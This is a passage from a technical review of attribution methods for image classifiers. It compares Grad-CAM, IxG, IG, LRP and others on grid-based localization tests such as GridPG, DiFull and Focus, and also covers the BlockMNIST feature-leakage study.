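| Rao and colleagues | 2×2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Arias-Duart and colleagues | 2×2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

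A score is therefore hard to interpret without its chance level. Rao and colleagues tested both grid sizes on CIFAR-10 and found generally lower scores on 3×3 grids. Some drop is expected even if the maps are equally selective, because the chance level is lower on a larger grid.

All three benchmarks discard negative attribution values, which can hide a real difference between cells. Suppose the goldfish cell contains +30 and −24, and each of the other three cells contains +30 and −34. The net totals of +6 and −4 favour the goldfish cell, but the score is 0.25, the chance level, because all four cells have the same positive total. A noisy map can therefore score badly even when its net totals per cell are informative. Smoothing the map first can change the score, because neighbouring positive and negative values cancel. For the plain gradient, Rao and colleagues use absolute values, so every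 value counts as positive.

If a map has no positive values, the formula divides zero by zero. Rao and colleagues set the score to 0 in this case, while *DAVE* drops the grid. If this happened for 10 maps out of 100 and the other 90 averaged 0.8, the mean would be 0.72 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second.

Enlarging a coarse attribution map with bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring positions, so some attribution crosses the border between cells. For a 448-pixel grid, the final layer of a ResNet has 14 by 14 positions, each representing a block 32 pixels wide. At this resolution, a map that is uniform inside the correct cell and zero elsewhere scores about 0.96 after enlargement instead of 1. The loss is greater if the attribution is concentrated at a border. A single active position next to one border loses an eighth of its attribution to the neighbouring cell, and one in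 the corner where all four cells meet loses almost a quarter. These losses are small compared with the gap between chance and a good score, but they matter when two late-layer methods both score above 0.9.

**Selecting confident images.** The threshold of 0.99 excludes images on which the network is wrong or unsure, so the scores describe its behaviour on easy images, which may not be the ones people most want explained. Methods can still be compared fairly on one network, since they all get the same grids. It is less straightforward to compare networks, because *How to Probe* selects the most confident images separately for each one, and their scores can therefore come from different images.

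Networks train on single photographs, so a grid is an unusual input. Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that this matters little because each cell is an unaltered image from the original dataset, and only the pixels along the borders, with the few activations they affect, are unlike the training data. By contrast, tests that blank out or distort parts of an image change its content. Their argument works well for a ResNet because its logit is an average over positions, and each photograph contributes to that average separately, apart from effects near the borders.

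It is less convincing for VGG networks, whose fully connected layers take 7 × 7 positions as input, while a 2 × 2 grid produces 14 × 14 after the last pooling layer. Rao and colleagues slide the fully connected layers across these positions and average the results from all 64 places they fit. Only four of those places lie within a single photograph, and the other 60 cover parts of two or four. Arias-Duart and colleagues use a pooling layer to shrink the activations to 7 × 7. The fully connected layers, which were trained on single photographs filling the frame, then receive four photographs at half the usual width. This might be one reason the position of the cats affected the Focus score on VGG-16.

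### When another cell contains real evidence

GridPG assumes that only the cell showing a class contains positive evidence for it. Each grid combines images from different classes that the network classifies confidently, to try to ensure this. Rao and colleagues reason that an image confidently assigned to one class should contain little evidence for any other.

An image classified with high confidence can still contain strong evidence for another class, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To reach a confidence of 0.99, the top logit has to exceed the runner-up by about 4.6, but the runner-up can also be high. Suppose a photograph of a husky gives a logit of 18 for "husky", 12 for "malamute" and about 0 for everything else. The photograph passes the threshold with 99.8% confidence in "husky", even though it also contains a lot of evidence for "malamute".

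A 2×2 grid could combine this husky photograph, which has a "malamute" logit of 12, with a malamute photograph that has a logit of 18 for that class and two unrelated images that have logits of 0. Ignoring border effects, a ResNet's "malamute" logit for the whole grid is (18 + 12 + 0 + 0)/4 = 7.5, and the husky contributes 40% of it. If all the contributions are positive, a map that shows them correctly gets a localization score of 0.6, while a map that wrongly ignores the husky gets 1.

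Rao and colleagues show a real case of this kind in a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly when shown alone. The occlusion map for the dog in the upper left marks both dogs, so covering the second dog must have changed the logit for the first dog's breed. GridPG still gives the map a lower score for marking the second dog.

A grid can contain closely related classes. About 120 of ImageNet's thousand classes are dog breeds, so if all classes are equally likely, about 7% of 2×2 grids contain at least two dogs. Unrelated classes can also share features. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that an iguana sometimes counted as evidence for "peacock" in a ResNet-18. The Grad-CAM map for "peacock" highlighted the round scale on the iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus was 0.49 for a mosaic in which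 this scale was clearly visible and 0.82 for one in which it was hardly visible.

Arias-Duart and colleagues use low Focus scores to look for biases in the network. They find the pairs of classes with the lowest mean Focus, and a person then examines the best and worst mosaics for each pair. Some scores are low because evidence is missing from the correct cell, rather than present in a wrong one. For example, the network had trouble finding evidence for "classroom" in an image of a classroom without tables. They acknowledge that Focus underestimates a method's reliability, since evidence for a class can appear in images of other classes, and they call a perfect score unrealistic.

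This problem matters most when attribution methods have similar scores. Shared features could explain a difference between 0.90 and 0.95, so the lower-scoring method may be the more faithful one, but they can't plausibly explain why one method scores near 0.25 and another near 0.9 on the same grids. Rao and colleagues designed DiFull and DiPart to remove the ambiguity by disconnecting each class score from the other cells.

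### Looking at the whole range of maps

A mean score doesn't show whether a method is mediocre on every grid or good on most and terrible on a few. Papers often add example maps, but the choice of examples can make almost any method look good. Rao and colleagues propose AggAtt (aggregate attributions) as a more systematic way to look at the maps. It works because the correct cell can be in the same place in every grid.

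All the maps for the class in the upper left cell are sorted by localization score, from best to worst. If two maps have the same score, the one with more attribution in the correct cell comes first. The sorted maps are then divided at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles, and the maps within each of the six bins are averaged. The bins at the ends are narrow because most methods behaved consistently over the middle of the range and differed mainly in their best and worst cases. With 500 grids, the best and worst bins contain ten maps each. All the averages for one method share a brightness scale, so a faint average indicates weak attribution.

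The average of a bin shows which cells received attribution but blurs the detail within them, because the objects are in different places in different photographs. Rao and colleagues therefore also show the median example from each bin. In the worst bins, IxG and Grad-CAM maps at the final layer often mark features in other cells that fit the class being explained. The network may have used those features, so we can't tell from a low GridPG score whether the method or the network is responsible.

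## Localization scores measured from the first layer to the last

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) measures GridPG at every convolutional layer of VGG11 and every block of ResNet18 to separate the effect of a method's formula from that of the layer where it is applied. The extended study takes its main results from the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152 and adds ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, bringing the total to seven networks.

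### Twelve methods at three depths

Five of the twelve methods pass a signal backwards from the logit: the plain gradient, IxG, IG, LRP and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that also blocks negative values at every ReLU. Another five combine a layer's channels into one map: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. The last two, occlusion and RISE, blank out pixels at the input and activations at later layers. Because the arrays at later layers are smaller, Rao and colleagues shrank the occlusion patch from 16 pixels to 5 positions.

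The main results use the 2×2 ImageNet grids described earlier and compare three layers in each network:

| Network | Layer | Positions on a 448-pixel grid | Convolutions left in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Pixels | 448 × 448 | 16 |
| VGG19 | Conv9 (middle) | 56 × 56 | 7 |
| VGG19 | Conv16 (final) | 28 × 28 | 0 |
| ResNet152 | Pixels | 448 × 448 | 151 |
| ResNet152 | Conv3_x (middle) | 56 × 56 | 117 |
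| ResNet152 | Conv5_x (final) | 14 × 14 | 0 |

The middle layers of VGG19 and ResNet152 have the same resolution but different depths. Conv3_x is the second of ResNet152's four stages, and more than three quarters of the network's convolutions come after it. A middle-layer map on ResNet152 therefore covers the computation of many more later layers than one on VGG19. The extended study avoids this problem by plotting curves over all depths for all seven networks.

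### GridPG scores by method

A GridPG score of 0.25 is chance level. The scores appear only in box plots and curves, not in a table, but most of the differences are large enough to describe in words.

| Method | At the pixels | In between | At the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IxG and IG | Near chance | Steady rise | Good |
| Grad-CAM | Median below chance | Poor until close to the end | Good |
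| LRP, positive contributions only | High | High | High |
| Occlusion | Good on about half the grids | Rise | Good |
| RISE | Good on about half the grids | Poor | Poor on about half the grids |

At the input pixels, positive attribution from IxG and IG was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the final layer, both methods localized about as well as Grad-CAM. This was guaranteed for ResNet152, because the formulas coincide when global average pooling follows the layer. The similar scores on VGG19 are more informative, because its three fully connected layers allow the maps to differ.

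The agreement on VGG19 also holds for individual grids. When Rao and colleagues ranked the grids by localization score for each method, the final-layer rankings for IxG, IG, Grad-CAM and occlusion were very similar. A grid's rank under Grad-CAM at the final layer was a weak predictor of its rank under a pixel-level method. The rank correlation with IG at the pixels was only 0.30 on VGG19 and 0.16 on ResNet152, and with IxG at the pixels it was 0.20 and 0.10.

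By contrast, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM score poorly through most of the network and improve only near the final layer. Ablation-CAM weights each channel by how far the class score drops when that channel is removed. At the input pixels, Grad-CAM and most of its variants highlight edges in all four cells regardless of the class, as expected from averaging the gradient over positions.

The median may be below chance because the scores are skewed. If the maps ignored the class, the four maps for one grid would be identical, and their scores would add up to 1 and average 0.25, which is chance. But a photograph full of edges might receive 0.55 of the attribution and the other three 0.15 each, which would make the median 0.15.

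IxG and IG keep the gradient differences that Grad-CAM averages away, and their localization scores rise more steadily, improving earlier in the network. These differences must therefore contain some information about where the class is, which the algebra alone could not establish. But IxG and IG still localize poorly at the middle layer, which Rao and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients.

Using the final layer does not help the plain gradient or Guided Backpropagation in five of the seven networks. These networks, all except the two VGGs, apply global average pooling there, so both methods score 0.25 on every grid. On VGG19, the maps of both methods favor the correct cell only slightly and have a checkerboard pattern caused by the max-pooling layer after the last convolution.

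LayerCAM gives weak and noisy maps at the input layer, much like IxG. It improves by the final layer, but on VGG19 it and the other Grad-CAM variants still localize poorly on about half the grids. RISE has a more basic problem because it assigns credit to a position outside the correct cell whenever that position shares a mask with positions inside. Using 6,000 masks instead of 1,000 gave similar results on a subset of the experiments.

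When Rao and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, they found trends similar to those on ImageNet. They used a shortened VGG11, removing its last two convolutions so that the final layer would keep 4 × 4 positions per image.

### LRP and its γ parameter

Unlike the other methods, whose scores rise with depth, LRP scores well even at the pixels. But LRP is a family of rules, and its good scores depend on which rule is used in the convolutional layers.

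Each rule states how a unit's relevance, its share of the class score, passes to the units that feed it. Let $z_{jk}$ be the contribution of unit $j$ to unit $k$, meaning the activation of $j$ times the weight between them, and let $z_{jk}^+$ be the same number with negative values set to zero. Leaving out biases, the γ-rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i \left( z_{ik} + \gamma z_{ik}^+ \right)} \, R_k$$

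With γ = 0, positive and negative contributions count equally. As γ grows, the positive ones count for more, and in the limit only they count. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and two inputs, which contribute +3 and −2:

| γ | First input receives | Second input receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 |

The two shares always add up to 1, but with γ = 0 the positive share is 3. If the same split repeats one layer down, the positive shares total 13 and the negative ones −12. The net relevance is still 1, but GridPG counts only the positive values, wherever they lie in the image. With infinite γ, the positive total stays at 1 through any number of layers.

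Rao and colleagues tested γ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and infinity on VGG19 and ResNet152. Localization was poor at values up to 0.01, particularly at the pixels. It was good at every layer of both networks at the higher values, including 0.25, which is common in practice. Because the network and the grids stayed the same, the difference must come from the treatment of negative contributions.

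They explain that relevance keeps its sign when it passes down only through positive contributions, so final-layer positions that count for the class give positive values to the pixels below them, and positions that count against it give negative values. The pixel map therefore keeps the final layer's division between evidence for and against the class. LRP with γ = 0 already localizes well at the final layer, where it resembles IxG and IG, so the pixel map also localizes well.

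I find this explanation convincing, and it makes the high score at the pixels much less impressive. The map has the resolution of the photograph, but it picks the right cell because of the last few layers. The network also uses negative contributions in the earlier convolutional layers, and the map leaves these out. LRP can even produce very different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so a good score under one set of rules is not enough reason to trust the map.

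### The pointing game layer by layer

Rebuffi and colleagues (2020) had already compared layers with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007. They computed each method's maps at several depths of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on VOC. The table gives the hit rate at the layer where each method did best, first for all images and then for the difficult subset of small objects in mixed scenes.

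| Method | Best layer, ResNet-50 | Hit rate (%) | Best layer, VGG-16 | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Final | 90.3 / 82.3 | Final | 86.6 / 74.0 |
| IxG | Final | 90.2 / 81.9 | Final | 86.4 / 74.5 |
| Selective NormGrad | Final | 87.4 / 77.0 | Final | 86.0 / 72.6 |
| NormGrad | Third of four stages | 84.6 / 72.2 | Fourth of five blocks | 81.9 / 64.8 |
| Plain gradient | Second of four stages | 83.9 / 70.3 | Final / fourth block | 86.6 / 66.4 |

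The half-point differences between Grad-CAM and IxG, measured with a different metric and different images, support the agreement that Rao and colleagues found between the two methods. Grad-CAM did worse at every earlier layer of ResNet-50 than at the last, and at most layers it did worse than pointing at the centre of the photograph.

The plain gradient's results also match the algebraic prediction. On ResNet-50, it can't localize at the final layer and does best much earlier in the network. On VGG-16, which has no global average pooling, it does best at the final layer when scored on all images, and one block earlier when scored on only the difficult ones.

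In Rebuffi and colleagues' table, only Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16 had its best score at the input, though they remark that no method did best at the earliest layer. Even there, it hit only 75.8% of all images and 53.0% of the difficult ones, well below Grad-CAM and IxG.

Early layers look better on these hit rates than on GridPG, because a noisy map can peak on the object even when most of its positive attribution lies elsewhere.

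### Combining maps from several layers

If early maps are fine but noisy and late maps coarse but specific to the class, a combination might have the advantages of both. With $m_j$ for the map at layer $j$ and $v_j$ for its weight, Rebuffi and colleagues tried a weighted sum and a weighted product:

$$M = \sum_j v_j \, m_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad M = \prod_j m_j^{\,v_j}$$

A location near zero in any heavily weighted map is also near zero in the product. The weights tested were equal values, values proportional to depth, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer's activations, and the spread of those activations between images.

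The best combination raised IxG from 90.2% to 91.2% on ResNet-50 and from 86.4% to 86.9% on VGG-16. The gains were larger on difficult images, from 81.9% to 83.8% on ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% on VGG-16, and no other method in the comparison reached these four results. The products with accuracy weights improved IxG and selective NormGrad in all four cases. However, the best combination was picked from eight, which tends to make it look slightly better than it is, so I wouldn't put much weight on a half-point gain.

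Poorly chosen weights lower localization scores. On VGG-16, activations vary less between images in the last two layers than just before them, even though a linear classifier identifies the class more easily from those last two layers. Weights based on this variation therefore give the most useful layers too little influence, and the product for IxG lost 2.9 points on all images and 6.8 on the difficult ones.

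Combining maps across layers barely helped Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and hurt it on VGG-16, where even the best combination lowered its score from 86.6% to 80.6%. Grad-CAM's maps from early layers contain too little information about the class to be worth adding.

### Class sensitivity

Rebuffi and colleagues then tested directly whether maps depend on the class. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, they computed a VGG-16 map for the class with the highest predicted score and another for the class with the lowest. For a photograph of a dog, these classes might be a dog and a spider. If a method responds to the class, the correlation between the two maps should be near zero.

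For Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backprop, the correlation was close to 1 at all layers, so the map for the spider was almost the same as the map for the dog. IxG and Grad-CAM, which sum signed values over channels, gave negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues interpreted the negative correlations as a sign that the network had learned to treat features of one class as evidence against the other. That seems reasonable, and a negative correlation at least shows that the map depends on the class.

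The result for Excitation Backprop helps to explain LRP's success. Excitation Backprop passes the score down through positive weights only, much as LRP does with infinite γ, yet its maps hardly depend on the class. The LRP configuration that did so well on GridPG keeps negative contributions only in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which is probably where its maps become specific to the class. Dropping negative contributions in the convolutional layers preserves this specificity, but dropping them in the last layers too would remove it.

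### The Focus scores

The Focus study by Arias-Duart and colleagues (2021) compares methods only at their customary layers, but it prints its scores. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, with a chance level of 0.5, the means were:

| Method | Layer | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last convolution | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| LRP | Pixels | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Last convolution | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
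| IG | Pixels | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | Pixels | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over copies of the image with added random noise. Arias-Duart and colleagues call IG and SmoothGrad "quasi-random" and recommend Grad-CAM and LRP. The layer-wise results show that their verdict on IG applies to IG computed at the pixels. With a baseline of zeros, IG computed at the last convolution would have matched Grad-CAM on ResNet-18.

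Even at the pixels, IG sometimes scored well above chance. On photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene, it scored 0.69 with ResNet-18 and 0.53 with VGG-16. The version of LRP in this comparison counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, as in the configuration Rao and colleagues found to work best. LRP scored highest in 3 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and Grad-CAM in 8. LRP's scores varied more from mosaic to mosaic, and it did worst with the less accurate networks.

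Focus scores can be roughly converted to GridPG scores. IG's Focus score of 0.56 on VGG-16 means that an image of the right class received about 1.3 times as much positive attribution as one of a wrong class. In a grid with one correct cell out of four, that ratio would give a GridPG score of 0.30. Grad-CAM's 0.84 corresponds to a ratio of 5.4 and a GridPG score of about 0.64. Scores on Rao and colleagues' own grids could well be higher, because those grids contain only photographs that the network classifies confidently.

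Grad-CAM++ uses the same layer as Grad-CAM but scored much lower in all 12 combinations. It builds its weights from positive gradients only, so it too loses evidence against the class where that evidence matters most. The same loss probably lowers LayerCAM's score at the final layer.

### What a late layer leaves out

An attribution method can get a good score at the final layer fairly easily. On a ResNet, the choice of images already makes a good score likely. The grid's logit is an average over positions, so the IxG total in each cell is about a quarter of the logit that the cell's photograph would produce alone. Suppose the four photographs, shown alone, have "goldfish" logits of 18, 2, 1 and 1. The cell totals are then 4.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and if no position has a negative attribution, the localization score is 0.82. Photographs that pass the 0.99 threshold usually have a similar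 gap between their logits, and any method that handles one linear layer correctly will reproduce it.

In principle, a final-layer activation in ResNet152 can depend on the entire 448-pixel grid, since the 36 blocks of the third stage alone widen its receptive field by more than 1,100 pixels. If activations depended equally on all four photographs, no final-layer map could single out the right cell. The high scores are therefore evidence that most of the influence on an activation in this network comes from its own part of the image, at least at the scale of a photograph. They don't show that the influence comes from the 32-pixel block under the activation, although an overlay gives that impression.

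Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off. Maps near the input explain more of the network and have finer detail, but they often localize poorly and are "not very helpful to end users". Maps near the output pick out the object, but they are coarse and explain little of the network. For a single 224-pixel photograph, the final layer of ResNet152 has only 7 × 7 positions, which is enough to distinguish a horse from a watermark in the corner but not to show which letters of the watermark mattered.

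Resolution and depth are hard to separate, because both change at every pooling layer. VGG-16's last three convolutions are an exception, as they all have 14 × 14 positions. *Towards Better Explanations* (2021) tested LIFT-CAM, another method that gives each channel one weight, at each of these layers. The test measured how far the class score falls when the network receives only the highlighted part of the image, so a smaller drop is better. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the average drop was 29.2% at the last convolution, 30.2% one layer earlier and 32.1% two layers earlier. Maps from the earlier layers were slightly worse even at the same resolution, which suggests that the decline within the last block is gradual.

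Low resolution can also raise a map's localization score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) averaged all maps over the same blocks of 16 × 16 pixels before scoring them with the pointing game, and the leading methods' scores moved closer together. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and LRP with the γ-rule scored highest. Part of the usual gap between coarse and fine maps therefore comes from comparing them at different resolutions.

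Several methods merge maps from different layers to try to avoid the trade-off. Jiang and colleagues report better object localization and segmentation from their combined LayerCAM maps than from existing methods. *Region-CAM* (2025) also reports that LayerCAM covers more of the object and captures finer detail, but finds its maps discontinuous, with several separate peaks on one object. *Combi-CAM* (2026) merges layers in networks that predict where a photograph was taken. Merging makes a map more detailed, but the merged map no longer explains one particular head of the network. If the late map dominates the result, the early maps may add sharp outlines but explain little about what the early layers did.

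### Newer networks

The layer-wise GridPG results, which Rao and colleagues measured in 2022 and 2023, are for seven old networks that date from between 2014 and 2017. More recent comparisons mostly vary the network or the method rather than the depth. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, and reports that localization breaks down on particular architectures instead of declining uniformly.

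*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests five networks, including ResNet-152, and finds that LRP and RISE best balance localization, robustness to noise and faithfulness. RISE's good result is surprising given its poor GridPG scores. The certified test keeps only pixels whose importance stays stable when the image is noisy, which may favour RISE because it already averages over many random masks.

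*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) introduces a convolutional network designed to keep its feature maps aligned with the classes throughout. Its raw feature maps begin to show some visual similarity to Grad-CAM around layer 9, correlate strongly with it from layer 21 onwards, and match it perfectly at the penultimate layer. This suggests that training and architecture can make class information appear earlier in a network, although agreement with Grad-CAM is not a localization score.

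In any new architecture whose head begins with global average pooling, IxG and Grad-CAM will still agree at the final layer, and the plain gradient will still localize only at chance level. This holds even if nonlinear layers follow the pooling, though IG can then differ from IxG and Grad-CAM. The formulas don't guarantee how well IxG and IG localize at the pixels or in the middle of the network, so this has to be measured again for each new architecture.

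## Tests in which the source of the evidence is known

When a GridPG map highlights an incorrect cell, either the attribution method is wrong or the network used something in that cell. Rao and colleagues separate these possibilities by changing the network. In their DiFull test, the incorrect cells have no connection to the class score, so any attribution there is an error. Other researchers change the data instead, training networks on images in which only one region contains information about the class.

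### Disconnecting the cells

DiFull uses 2×2 grids of confidently classified photographs, as GridPG does, but processes them differently:

1. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone. The result is the same as running the layers over the whole grid with a filter's weights set to zero wherever it reaches into a neighbouring cell.
2. Each cell gets its own copy of the head, which receives only that cell's activations.
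3. The attribution method explains the logit that one of these heads gives to the class in its own cell.
4. The map covers the whole grid, and its localization score is calculated as in GridPG.

No pixel outside the correct cell can change the logit in this setup. Blanking out the other photographs would give a weaker guarantee, because a grey patch is still an input whose shape and position can affect the network. Even with the extra heads, the convolutional layers do the same amount of computation as in GridPG, and a VGG classifier runs only at the 4 places that lie within a single photograph, instead of at all 64.

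DiPart separates the cells less completely than DiFull, because the convolutional layers run over the whole grid and only the pooling is local. Each head uses just the activations above its own cell, but an activation near a border can depend on pixels across it. This doesn't affect maps at the final layer, since the other cells' activations don't enter the head. Maps at the input pixels can show some influence from across the border, but on VGG19 the gradient-based maps spilled over only into a narrow strip around the correct cell. Scores on DiFull and DiPart were very similar for all methods, which is reassuring because DiPart leaves the convolutional layers as they were trained.

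Both tests also repeat a class within each grid, so the top left and bottom right cells show different photographs of, for example, goldfish. Rao and colleagues score only the maps for these two cells, which gives 2,000 maps from 1,000 grids. Repeating the class exposes methods that mark goldfish wherever they appear. Each map still has only one correct cell, because the classification head for one goldfish cell has no connection to the other.

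### Grad-CAM and the second goldfish

For example, a single channel that responds to goldfish and has one position per cell is active in both goldfish cells. But the logit being explained comes from the top left head, so only the top left activation has a gradient.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
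| Input×Gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, which gives 1/4, and multiplies every activation by that average, so half of its map lies on a goldfish that could not have affected the logit.

On a ResNet the problem is more general than the example suggests. Let the grid have $Z$ positions at the final layer, a quarter of them in each cell. A head that pools over one cell gives every activation in that cell a gradient of $4w_k/Z$, and all other activations a gradient of zero. The average over the grid is $w_k/Z$, the same as for a single head pooling over all four cells. Disconnecting three quarters of the image therefore leaves the Grad-CAM map unchanged, apart from small effects at the borders. A grid of four different classes would not reveal this, because the activations are usually enough to locate the right photograph.

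These findings are not evidence against Grad-CAM at the final layer of an ordinary ResNet, where the map is exact because the head treats all positions alike. The error matters when the head treats positions differently, as VGG's fully connected layers do. Rao and colleagues mention networks that have learned to rely on one fixed region of the image. If the same feature also appears outside that region, Grad-CAM can highlight it there even though the network does not use it.

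### DiFull scores by method and layer

As with GridPG, the scores appear as box plots, and the differences between groups of methods are large.

| Method | At the pixels | At the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, IxG, IG, Guided Backpropagation, LayerCAM | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | Poor, with edges marked in all four cells | Attribution on both photographs of the class |
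| Occlusion | Near perfect | Slightly lower |
| RISE | Good on about half the grids | Good on about half the grids |

The four methods that give each channel a single weight did worse at the final layer here than on GridPG because of the repeated class. LayerCAM, from the same family, avoids this error because it keeps a separate gradient for every position. IxG and Grad-CAM were nearly tied at the final layer on GridPG, but their scores diverge on DiFull.

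The smaller losses come from how the maps are made. Enlarging a coarse map spreads some attribution across the border between cells. Occlusion does too, because when a patch that straddles the border changes the logit, positions on the wrong side receive some of the attribution. At the final layer of ResNet152, the patch is five positions wide and a cell only seven, so this happens often. RISE fails because of its shared masks, as it did on GridPG.

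### A test that gradient methods cannot fail

An obvious objection to these results is that the IxG and IG scores follow from the construction. The gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero for every possible image. IxG multiplies the pixel's value by that zero, and IG averages zeros along its path. Both must therefore assign the pixel zero attribution, so running the experiment only confirms that the code works.

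A map can also get a perfect score while containing very little information. Guided Backpropagation passes DiFull, although its maps hardly depended on the class in Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison. The plain gradient at the final layer of a ResNet also passes, with a map that is just a uniform square covering the correct cell. On GridPG, this method scores 0.25 on every grid.

Rao and colleagues reply that a high DiFull score is necessary but not sufficient for a good method. They call the test a "coarse sanity check" that any faithful method should pass, though several popular ones fail. This defence is fair, but it makes the test one-sided. DiFull provides good evidence against RISE, and against Grad-CAM wherever positions are not interchangeable, but almost none in favour of IxG, which passes at the pixels even though its maps there score near chance on GridPG. Only the final-layer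 maps of IxG and IG do well on both tests, and Rao and colleagues recommend them as an alternative to Grad-CAM where coarse localization is enough.

### How LRP can credit a disconnected cell

LRP also scored near perfectly on DiFull, but nothing guarantees this. Rao and colleagues show this by rewriting the head so that its output stays the same for every image but the LRP map moves to the wrong cells. Their counterexample uses the $z^+$-rule, the version of LRP that passes relevance down only through positive contributions.

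The test adds a linear layer between the last activations and the classification layer. Most of its neurons carry forward what the original head computed from the correct cell. Two more neurons take input from the other cells. One sums all their activations, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the classification layer with the same weight, so their contributions always cancel.

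Suppose the correct cell contributes 2 to the logit, the activations in the other cells add up to 9, and the two extra neurons have a weight of 2.

| Source | Contribution to the logit | Relevance under the $z^+$-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cell | 2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron with the positive sum | 18 | 1.8 |
| Neuron with the negative sum | −18 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The rule ignores the −18 and divides the relevance in proportion to 2 and 18. The positive neuron receives 90% and passes it on to cells that have no influence on the logit. If its weight were 22 instead of 2, its share would be 99%. In Rao and colleagues' demonstration on VGG19, almost all of the attribution moved to the disconnected cells.

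IxG is unaffected because the gradients through the two neurons cancel, just as their outputs do. LRP with γ = 0 would also be unaffected, because it would send relevance of +18 and −18 to the same activations, where they would cancel. LRP's weakness comes from discarding negative contributions, which also gives it high GridPG scores at the pixels.

The counterexample doesn't show that the high GridPG scores are wrong, because training is unlikely to produce two neurons that cancel exactly, and the configuration with those scores uses the $z^+$-rule only in the convolutional layers. But a milder form of the problem comes up in ordinary use. Before applying LRP to a ResNet, one has to either merge each batch normalization with a neighbouring layer, as Rao and colleagues do, or rewrite it as a separate one-by-one convolution. The two resulting networks compute the same function, but LRP can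 give them different maps.

### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

DiFull changes the network to control which pixels can affect the logit. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) instead controlled the data to test a common assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

They began with ordinary datasets and a measure called DiffROAR. It ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and builds two new datasets from the ranking. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom $k$ percent, with everything else set to zero. A new network then trains on each dataset:

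$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

If the ranking is informative, a classifier trained on the top-ranked pixels should perform better, and the difference should be positive. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. Training new networks matters because the original network was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

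For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. On pictures of clothing, it was mostly no larger than for a random ranking. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten broad ImageNet classes, it was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40, so keeping the pixels with the smallest gradients produced the better classifier. With 20% of the pixels kept, the difference was about −5 points for a DenseNet-121, 2 for an Inception network and 1 for VGG11.

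Adversarial training changed this. It trains a network on images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible, so that the network learns to resist such alterations. At the same 20%, adversarially trained versions of the last three networks scored around 15 points. The difference stayed positive for the adversarially trained networks on all four datasets and grew with the size of the alterations used in training. These networks were less accurate on unaltered images, as adversarially trained networks usually are.

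Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR still assumes the new networks rely on the same features as the original one, which nobody can check on real photographs. To avoid this problem, they built a dataset in which they knew where the information was.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

A BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on this task, and setting the whole null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions.

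The gradients of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network nevertheless highlighted both blocks after standard training. After adversarial training, they highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten. On the four ordinary datasets, gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and uncorrelated with their earlier values. This suggests that randomness left over from the starting weights has little effect on them.

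Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage: the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained networks on a version with the digit always on top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit. (These networks fell to about 55% accuracy when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned its position along with its shape, convolutions notwithstanding.)

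Leakage can arise even in an image with only two positions, where one holds a feature of +1 or −1 that gives the class and the other holds 0. The score $x_1 + x_2$ classifies every such image correctly. For the image (1, 0), its gradient is (1, 1), because a feature at the empty position would also have raised the score. The gradient correctly shows how changing each position would affect the score, but it is misleading as a map of the evidence because it gives equal weight to the empty position, which contributed nothing.

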